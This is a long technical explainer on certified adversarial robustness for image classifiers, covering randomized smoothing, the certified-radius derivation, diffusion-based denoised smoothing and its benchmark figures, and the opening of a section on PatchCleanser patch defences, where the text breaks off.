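# Certified Adversarial Robustness Without Training: The Claims, Their Conditions and Their Critics

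## What a robustness certificate is and how randomized smoothing produces one

Certified adversarial robustness is a mathematically proven guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Researchers look for such proofs because neural networks, which do most image classification, give wrong answers after tiny, deliberately chosen changes. A proof for a large network used to require training that network in a special way. Then Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined two published models without changing any of their parameters, and reported better certified results for small changes than those of networks trained for the purpose. They say the method needed no new technical ideas, and its guarantee follows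 mostly from a theorem that other researchers proved in 2019.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class, and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would move the image into that class while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The search is approximate, but it succeeded for every sample and network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

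In one of their comparisons, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can thus tolerate much more random noise than adversarial noise, and randomized smoothing relies on that difference.

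Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes an attacker is allowed to make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It requires testers to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, except for random numbers that the defender draws afresh for each query. Work on smoothing mostly limits the attacker's capabilities by capping the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel differences, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates, a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand by 8.

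### From failed attacks to proofs

Most published defences are empirical, meaning that the evidence for them is that their designers' attacks failed. The guide by Carlini and colleagues calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. The minimum standard is therefore to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of that defence. Many defences have failed this test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on an effect that stalls the usual attack procedures but that a modified attack can get around. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, still described progress on the problem of small changes to inputs as slow, and put part of the blame on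 evaluations that lacked rigour.

A robustness certificate proves that no change the threat model allows to a given input will alter the model's answer, which a list of failed attacks cannot prove. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change exists. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer, and they may give no answer even when the input is safe. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had scaled exact methods beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the outputs of single units), and that the conservative methods that reason through a network's layers had not reached ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, also found that the only workable certificates at ImageNet size were for smoothed classifiers.

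### The smoothed classifier

The idea of using noise to prove robustness came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a database with enough noise added to the computation that altering one record can shift the probabilities of the outputs only by a bounded amount. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a noisy network meets the privacy condition with parameter ε, a permitted change can raise or lower each class's average score by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small constant. So when the leading class's average score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, by a margin large enough to cover the constant, no permitted change can reverse their order. Their system, PixelDP, produced the first certificates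 on ImageNet. For 60% of test images its answer was correct and provably stable against changes of length up to 0.1, but ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

The noisy model was always more robust than the bound guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy argument and found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise. Nearly everyone now uses their version.

It starts from a base classifier f, the ordinary model that the defence wraps. To each pixel value of an input x, add an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Classify the noisy copy with f. Over all possible draws of the noise, f will return each class with some probability, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most probable one:

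g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + noise) = c] is largest.

Each noisy copy counts as one vote for a class. The winning class, A, receives a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up, B, receives a share p_B. The noise is much larger than the adversarial changes in question, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it "drowns out" these changes.

### How far the input can move before the vote flips

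The derivation uses Φ(t), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and its inverse Φ⁻¹, which turns a probability back into a distance in standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose there are two classes, and class A has a vote share p_A above one half at x. An attacker adds a change δ, so the noisy copies scatter around x + δ. Class A still wins if its share there is above one half. The certificate is based only on f's vote share at x, so it must hold for every base classifier with share p_A at x, including the one that gives A the smallest share at x + δ.

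Imagine designing that worst classifier. The designer must assign enough of the input space to A to collect a share p_A under the noise centred on x, and wants this territory to count for as little as possible under the noise centred on x + δ. The economical choice is to give A the points that are much likelier under the old noise than under the new. This is the content of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the new density to the old at a point z works out as

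exp(δᵀz / σ² + constant).

It depends on z only through δᵀz, which measures how far z lies along the direction of δ. A's region is therefore the half-space on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

That reduces a problem in perhaps 150,000 dimensions to one. The region has share p_A at x, so its boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of the attack. Moving the centre of the noise by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, uses up that much of the distance, and leaves A with a share of

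Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more classes, the worst classifier has a second half-space on the far side, which belongs to the runner-up B. As the input moves, B's share can grow to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead of B as long as its shrinking share is larger than B's growing one, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

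R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change to the input shorter than R. If all the votes not for A go to B, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the same result in a different way. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share, as a function of the image, can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The vote flips when this quantity falls from Φ⁻¹(p_A) to 0, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

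Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote shares alone. For any change δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different smoothed answer at x + δ. The certified radius is still only a lower bound for a given model, which may be robust well beyond it. For example, they construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies a radius as close to zero as one likes.

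### What the theorem asks of the base classifier

The proof requires almost nothing of the function f, which may be deterministic or random, of any architecture and size, and trained in any way. It uses only f's vote share and doesn't depend on the network's internals, which explains *SoK*'s finding about scale. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which still takes its Gaussian certificate from Cohen and colleagues, calls this independence the "black-box" property that makes smoothing applicable to any classifier without modification.

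Two conditions are easy to overlook. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) point out that the flat boundary appears only because the noise level is the same at x and at x + δ. And f must answer each noisy copy independently of what it has received and returned before. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give a function that breaks this rule: it returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, and anyone who certified it on the early calls would issue a false certificate. (Their main subject is rounding errors on real computers.)

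So a training-free defence is possible in principle. Any published classifier can be smoothed by adding noise to its input and counting the votes, and every certificate this produces is valid. But a classifier trained only on clean photographs may produce few worthwhile certificates. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderately high σ, clean and noisy images hardly overlap at all. The classifier's votes then scatter, p_A falls, and the radius shrinks or vanishes. Lecuyer and colleagues' certificates were also sound regardless of training, but when they trained without noise, certified accuracy fell to nearly zero. Both groups therefore trained with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still lists the dependence on noise training as one of two practical bottlenecks, because it weakens smoothing's standing as a defence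 that can be added afterwards. The method announced as "for free" avoids this dependence by placing a ready-made noise remover in front of the classifier.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. The standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies to measure how often the network predicts that class. Using separate samples keeps the guess from biasing the measurement.

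Chance may have inflated the observed share, so the procedure replaces it with a lower bound from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a 1934 method for estimating proportions. The bound is the smallest true share for which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability above 0.001. The procedure then sets p_B to one minus this bound, which can only make the radius smaller. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

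Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to one class. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and multiplying that by σ gives a radius of roughly 1.1. The same calculation gives the following radii for other counts and noise levels.

| Votes for the top class, of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 1.0 |
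|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The probability of 0.001 is the maximum chance that random sampling leads the procedure to issue a false certificate for any one input. Over a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore no more than about ten. A true certificate holds against every change within the radius, regardless of how the attacker chooses it.

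A deployed system has an easier task because it only has to name the winning class. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues might draw 100 noisy copies. It compares the top two counts with what a fair coin would produce, returns the leading class if the lead is too large to attribute to chance, and otherwise abstains. With an error probability of 0.001 and all 100 votes falling on two classes, the leader needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ at 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway, so accuracy was only slightly lower, at 65% compared with 69% for 10,000 copies.

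The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which uses exact vote shares, but the deployed system only estimates those shares by sampling. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but may be able to push the vote so close to even that the deployed system repeatedly abstains. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that one could prove a variant of the theorem that keeps a margin between the two classes. The ordinary certificate is not enough for applications in which abstaining is as bad as giving a wrong answer.

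### The ceiling on the radius

The last row of the table is the best case, in which every vote goes to the same class. The certified radius is still finite, because n votes cannot establish that the true share is 1. The best available lower bound on that share is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993, and Voráček and Hein give the corresponding radius as 3.8115 at σ = 1. The maximum radius is therefore about 3.81σ for any image and model. At σ = 0.25 it is 0.95, so this noise level cannot certify a radius of 1 with these values of α and n.

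The maximum certifiable radius grows very slowly with the number of votes. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per image for their ImageNet results, which lowers the maximum radius to 3.20σ at the same error probability.

On graphs of certified accuracy, the ceiling appears as a sudden drop to zero after a gentle decline. Súkeník and colleagues call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" and count them among the serious problems of smoothing. Part of the drop is an artefact of the statistics. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval is more conservative than necessary, especially for vote shares near 1, and proposes a randomized interval whose error probability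 is exactly α. This interval yields strictly stronger certificates from the same votes. It is still common practice to use 100,000 samples and the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable but does not show whether it is right. A classifier that labels every picture a dog would get the maximum radius for every input. Evaluations therefore use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within the threat model, including attacks not yet invented. At radius 0, the two measures are equal.

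Cohen and colleagues published both for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using base classifiers they had trained with noise. The ceilings here are 3.81 times σ.

| Noise level σ | Ceiling | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
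| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 come from the ceiling on the radius. A larger σ raises this ceiling but also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47% down the column.

This matters for reading headline figures, because papers usually report the best noise level for each radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, but no single model achieves both. The first result uses σ = 0.25, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and the second uses σ = 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 44%. Readers can also check such tables against the ceiling. The paper's summary table lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, but that noise level can certify a radius of at most 1.91. The detailed results in the appendix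 list the 19% under σ = 1.0.

### What "for free" would have to mean

The 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues reports a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, "without requiring any fine tuning or retraining of model parameters". This claim is narrower than the paper's title. Taken literally, "certified robustness for free" contains six claims, any of which can fail while the others hold.

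1. The proof is valid. The smoothing theorem has to apply to the system as built, with Gaussian noise at one fixed level and a base classifier that keeps no memory between copies.
2. The defence needs no training. Nobody changes a parameter of any component for its sake, though the models' earlier training does not count.
3. No accuracy is lost. The fair comparison for this is with the same classifier undefended, and a win over other certified models does not settle it.
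4. There is no other cost, in particular no extra computation for each answer. A procedure that classifies 100,000 noisy copies of one image starts at a disadvantage.
5. The implementation is sound. The theorem speaks of real numbers and true Gaussian noise, and a computer has neither.
6. The guarantee is useful, which means that the radius is large enough, and the threat model close enough to what attackers do, for the certificate to matter to someone who relies on the system.

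## Diffusion denoised smoothing: the method announced as "for free"

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that smoothing works badly with a classifier trained only on clean images. A smoothed version of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 classified 12% of the test images correctly and certified 4% at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed ResNet-110 classified about 10% correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes.

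### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a second network that takes the noisy image and estimates the clean one. They called this denoised smoothing. With the denoiser, the same ResNet-50 certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

They had to train the denoisers themselves, one for each noise level. The usual way to train a denoiser D is to minimise the mean squared error,

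E‖D(x + noise) − x‖²,

which is the average squared distance between the denoiser's output and the original image x. They got better results from what they call the stability objective, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised image differently from the clean one. Denoisers tuned in this way left strange artefacts in the pictures and still earned more certificates, since only the classifier's label counts in the vote. On ImageNet, training one denoiser on squared error took about 9 hours on four V100 graphics processors, and tuning it for stability took another 36 to 42.

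The stability objective requires the classifier's gradients, which an outsider may not have. Salman and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers using substitute classifiers. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 31%, compared with 33% with full access. They could then add denoisers to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. Certified accuracy rose on all four, but the test used only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. By the formula for the ceiling, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about 0.38.

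Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, did away with the separate denoiser for every noise level. The score function of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability density. At a noisy image y, it points in the direction in which y would most quickly become more probable. A result that goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1956 turns the score into a denoiser:

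x̂ = y + σ² · score(y).

This estimate has the smallest mean squared error of all possible estimates of the clean image. Lee trained one network to estimate the score at many noise levels and used it in the formula. With the same ResNet-50 as before, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 41%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 41% to 42%, and at radius 1.5 it fell from 13% to 6%.

### The algorithm, line by line

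A diffusion model is an image generator that works by removing noise. Its designers fix a schedule of timesteps t, each with a constant α_t between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. During training the model receives images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise)

and learns to predict the noise in them. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and works back through the timesteps. Carlini and colleagues noticed that a model with this training is already the denoiser that denoised smoothing needs, and that very good ones were available for download. Their algorithm takes under 15 lines of code.

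1. Find the timestep t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image x, and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once at timestep t to get an estimate x̂ of the clean image.
4. Give x̂ to the off-the-shelf classifier and record its answer as one vote.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise thousands of times, then compute the certified radius from the votes by the procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

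The first two steps are needed because smoothing and diffusion models add noise to an image differently. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to the unscaled image. A diffusion model is trained on images scaled by √α_t, with added noise of standard deviation √(1 − α_t). Multiplying the noisy image from smoothing by √α_t gives the image the right scale and its noise a standard deviation of √α_t · σ. This matches the diffusion model's noise level when σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

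Certified radii in the literature are measured with pixel values from 0 to 1, but these diffusion models take pixels from −1 to 1, so distances are twice as large on the model's scale. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual scale has σ = 1.0 on the model's scale, so α_t = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the noisy image is multiplied by √0.5, about 0.71. With the cosine schedule that the CIFAR-10 model's designers proposed, α_t reaches 0.5 almost exactly halfway through the timesteps. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes then agree, the formula gives a radius of 2.29 on the model's scale, which must be halved to get the correct radius of 1.15 on the usual scale.

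Timesteps are whole numbers, so the match in step 1 is usually slightly off. The certificate is still valid, because the algorithm adds noise at exactly level σ before running the diffusion model. The mismatch only means that the denoiser runs at a slightly suboptimal setting.

Step 3 uses the model's noise prediction. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) write out this step in full in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. If y is the noisy image before scaling and ε̂ is the predicted noise, the estimate is x̂ = y − σε̂. This is Lee's formula with −ε̂/σ in place of the score. The denoised image therefore differs from the original by σ(ε − ε̂), where ε is the true noise, so the same error in the predicted noise produces a larger error in the image when the noise level σ is higher.

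### Why the proof carries over

Scaling, denoising and classifying together form a single function,

F(z) = classifier(denoiser(√α_t · z)),

which takes a noisy image z and returns a class. The smoothing theorem holds for any such function, so F can serve as the base classifier. The timestep and α_t depend only on σ and are the same for every input, so the noise that reaches F is Gaussian at one fixed level, as the theorem requires.

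Before 2020, denoising had a poor reputation as a defence because attackers had broken a series of methods that tried to remove adversarial changes from images. Those methods had to remove changes whose form the attacker chose, whereas the denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into a Gaussian denoising problem. If the denoiser performs poorly, the votes become less consistent and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificates remain valid.

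The guarantee applies only to the smoothed combination of denoiser and classifier. The classifier alone is as easy to fool as before, so anyone who sends images directly to it has no protection.

### Certified accuracy in 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter classifier that is 88.6% accurate on its own. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares their certified accuracies with those of the earlier methods and with the best figure any specially trained model had reached at each radius, all as listed in their paper.

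| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Lee, learned score | 41% | 24% | 11% | – | – |
| Best specially trained model | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, off-the-shelf models | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The headline result is a 14-point lead at radius 0.5. That is too large to be explained by the choice of the 1,000 test images, which accounts for roughly three points either way. The lead shrinks to about 10 points at radius 1.0 and then disappears. Carlini and colleagues write that they outperform specially trained models up to radius 2 on ImageNet, but in their own table a trained model is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. They also write that they trail by 7 points at radius 3, but the gap in the table is 10.

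The row combines results from more than one noise level. The 71.1% comes from σ = 0.25 and the 13.1% from σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy is 60.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50.0%.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer (ViT) with 87 million, which alone classifies 97.9% of images correctly. Certification covered the whole test set and used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

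| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Lee, learned score | 60% | 42% | 28% | 19% |
| Best specially trained model | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues, off-the-shelf models | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |

Here the off-the-shelf models win at radius 0.25, practically tie at 0.5 and lose beyond it.

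Some of the success came from the classifiers, which were much stronger than those in earlier work and had been trained on larger image collections than the test sets' own training data. None of the earlier ImageNet models in the comparison had used extra data. Carlini and colleagues checked the effect on CIFAR-10 by replacing the ViT with a Wide-ResNet, a conventional network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, which is still far above the 41% and 42% of the earlier denoisers but below the 60.4% of the best specially trained model without extra data. So the diffusion model brought a large improvement, but catching up with special training also required the classifier's extra data. They report no such check for ImageNet, where the headline figure comes from.

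Carlini and colleagues suggest that the method is weak at large radii because a diffusion model given a very noisy image tends to "hallucinate" content, sometimes from the wrong class. The number of samples probably contributes too. Certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 allows at most three dissenting votes with 10,000 copies but about 100 with 100,000 copies, which is more than three times as large a share.

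### One step or many

A diffusion model normally takes hundreds of steps to turn noise into a picture. At each step it estimates the finished image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues keep only the first estimate, partly for speed, since every certificate needs thousands of denoised copies. More surprisingly, they also do so because classifiers recognised the one-step images more often than those denoised in many steps.

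In Carlini and colleagues' example pictures at σ = 1.0, one step produces a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original, while the full process produces a crisp, photorealistic image that may show a different object. The one-step estimate approximates the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, and an average is blurred wherever those images differ. The full process picks one possible image and fills in its details. This suits image generation, but a classifier needs details from the original photograph rather than ones the model has generated. Carlini and colleagues also argue from information theory that the noisy image already contains all the information about the original available to the model, and that adding fresh noise can only destroy some of it.

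If the fresh noise is at fault, a process with many steps and no added noise should do better, and it does. The EDM sampler, a deterministic procedure that needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per image, raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised copies of CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. The ViT gained less, 1.5 and 3.2 points, presumably because it already handled blurred images better. These figures are for single noisy copies and are not certified accuracies, but a more accurate base classifier generally gets more votes for the correct class. One-step denoising is therefore best seen as a low-compute choice that happens to beat the standard random process.

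*DensePure* (2022) uses the random reverse process but limits the harm from invented details. It takes the same diffusion models and classifiers, runs the reverse process 40 times on each noisy copy, and counts the classifier's majority answer as that copy's vote. A detail invented in one run is unlikely to recur in most of the others. Like one-step denoising, *DensePure* needs no training. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was higher, but it requires many more runs of the diffusion model.

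### Why a diffusion model beats a purpose-built denoiser

A diffusion model used for a single step does the same job as the denoisers of Salman and colleagues, which were trained for the exact noise level at which they would be used. One would expect a denoiser specialised in this way to work better. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used during training, and measured how often the unchanged ViT classified images correctly after one-step denoising.

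| Noise levels seen in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The standard full range, far beyond 1.0 | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

At σ = 0.5, the model trained on the full range of noise levels reached 72.3%, against 60.1% for the model trained only at that level. The single-level models also did poorly at other levels, with the one trained at 0.25 reaching only 16.2% at 0.5. A denoiser evidently learns something about images from other noise levels that carries over, although at σ = 1.0 the widest range did slightly worse than the range from 0 to 1.0. Lee's earlier improvement from using a single network for all levels fits this pattern. Carlini and colleagues attribute Lee's lower results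 to the quality of the diffusion models available at the time.

### What "free" meant

Carlini and colleagues call robustness free in the sense that they obtain their results, according to the abstract, by "relying exclusively on off-the-shelf pretrained models". Someone who wants a certified classifier can download two published models and connect them without further training. Changing the noise level requires no training either. This was already true of the single network that Lee trained, but Salman and colleagues had needed a new denoiser for each noise level.

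"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" does not claim that the models cost nothing to make, that clean accuracy stays the same, or that each prediction takes little computation. Its conclusion presents the method as a way to draw on the "vast resources" that others have spent on image generators and classifiers. The ViT in the CIFAR-10 test had been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 before its publisher released it, though not for robustness. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images improved the CIFAR-10 results further, but the paper describes this version as no longer strictly off-the-shelf.

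### The figures since 2022

Later work has improved on the 2022 figures, mostly by reintroducing some training. *DiffSmooth* (2023) passes the diffusion model's output to classifiers trained on noisy images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier. It reports 38.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 with a ResNet-110, compared with 30.9% for the training-free method with the same kind of network.

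The clearest training-free advance is on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses no separate classifier. Instead, a class-conditional diffusion model tries to denoise the image under each class in turn, and the method picks the class that gives the best prediction. With a single off-the-shelf diffusion model, it certified over 80% of images at radius 0.25 and over 70% at radius 0.5, compared with 76.7% and 63.0% for the 2022 method.

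Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest recent certified accuracies on ImageNet, but their method requires training. They search for the noise that most misleads the denoiser and classifier, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. The table compares their figures with those from 2022 and with two later reruns of the training-free method, one their own and one from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

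| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | Training for the defence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | none | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| The same method, rerun by Sun and colleagues | none | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% | – |
| The same method, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | none | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | classifier fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

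Neither rerun included σ = 0.25, so their first column should be compared with the 67.8% that Carlini and colleagues obtained at σ = 0.5. On that basis, the reruns are somewhat lower than the original but broadly confirm it, even though Hedayatnia and colleagues used a classifier with fewer than a third of the parameters. Their own 74% comes from only 100 images, where chance alone can shift a result by eight or nine points, so it does not establish a lead over the original 71.1%. The comparison with their rerun is more reliable, and there fine-tuning added 12 points at radius 0.5 and 16 at radius 3.0, where the training-free method had been weakest.

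Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) also report their biggest gains at large radii. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, they train one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. It beat the diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with much less computation per answer. Methods without a diffusion model or this kind of training have not caught up. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than every earlier model in its comparison except those that use diffusion models.

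## Masking defences against adversarial patches

Like randomized smoothing, masking defences can be applied to an existing classifier. They protect against strong changes confined to one part of an image, whereas randomized smoothing protects against faint changes spread over the whole image.

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. The attacker chooses the region's location but cannot change anything outside it. This threat model imitates a printed sticker on a real object. Most work on certificates assumes a single square patch with a known maximum size. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covering 2% of the area is 32 pixels wide. Turning it from black to white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √(32 × 32 × 3), or about 55, whereas smoothing certifies robustness to changes of roughly 0.5 to 3.

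Before *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), most certified defences against patches needed networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. The best of these defences classified about 55% of clean ImageNet images correctly. *PatchCleanser* works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions.

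### Masks that cover every possible patch

If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the classifier's input. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a set of masks placed so that any patch of the permitted size lies entirely under at least one of them.

Take a one-dimensional image of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough.

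| Mask | Pixels it hides | Patch positions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4, 4–5 |
| C | 4–6 | 4–5, 5–6 |

The stride s is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next. For a patch of width p, the masks need a width of

m = p + s − 1.

Suppose the first mask covers pixels 1 to m. The leftmost patch that sticks out of it starts at pixel m − p + 2. The second mask starts at pixel s + 1 and must start no later than that patch to cover it, which gives the formula. In the example, p and s are both 2, so m is 3. Mask C would start at pixel 5, but moves back one pixel to stay inside the image. A stride of 1 would reduce the mask width to two pixels but require five masks.

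For real images, the formula applies to height and width separately. The standard setting is a grid of 6 by 6 masks. With a 32-pixel patch on an ImageNet picture, the stride is 33, and each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser then works as follows.

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
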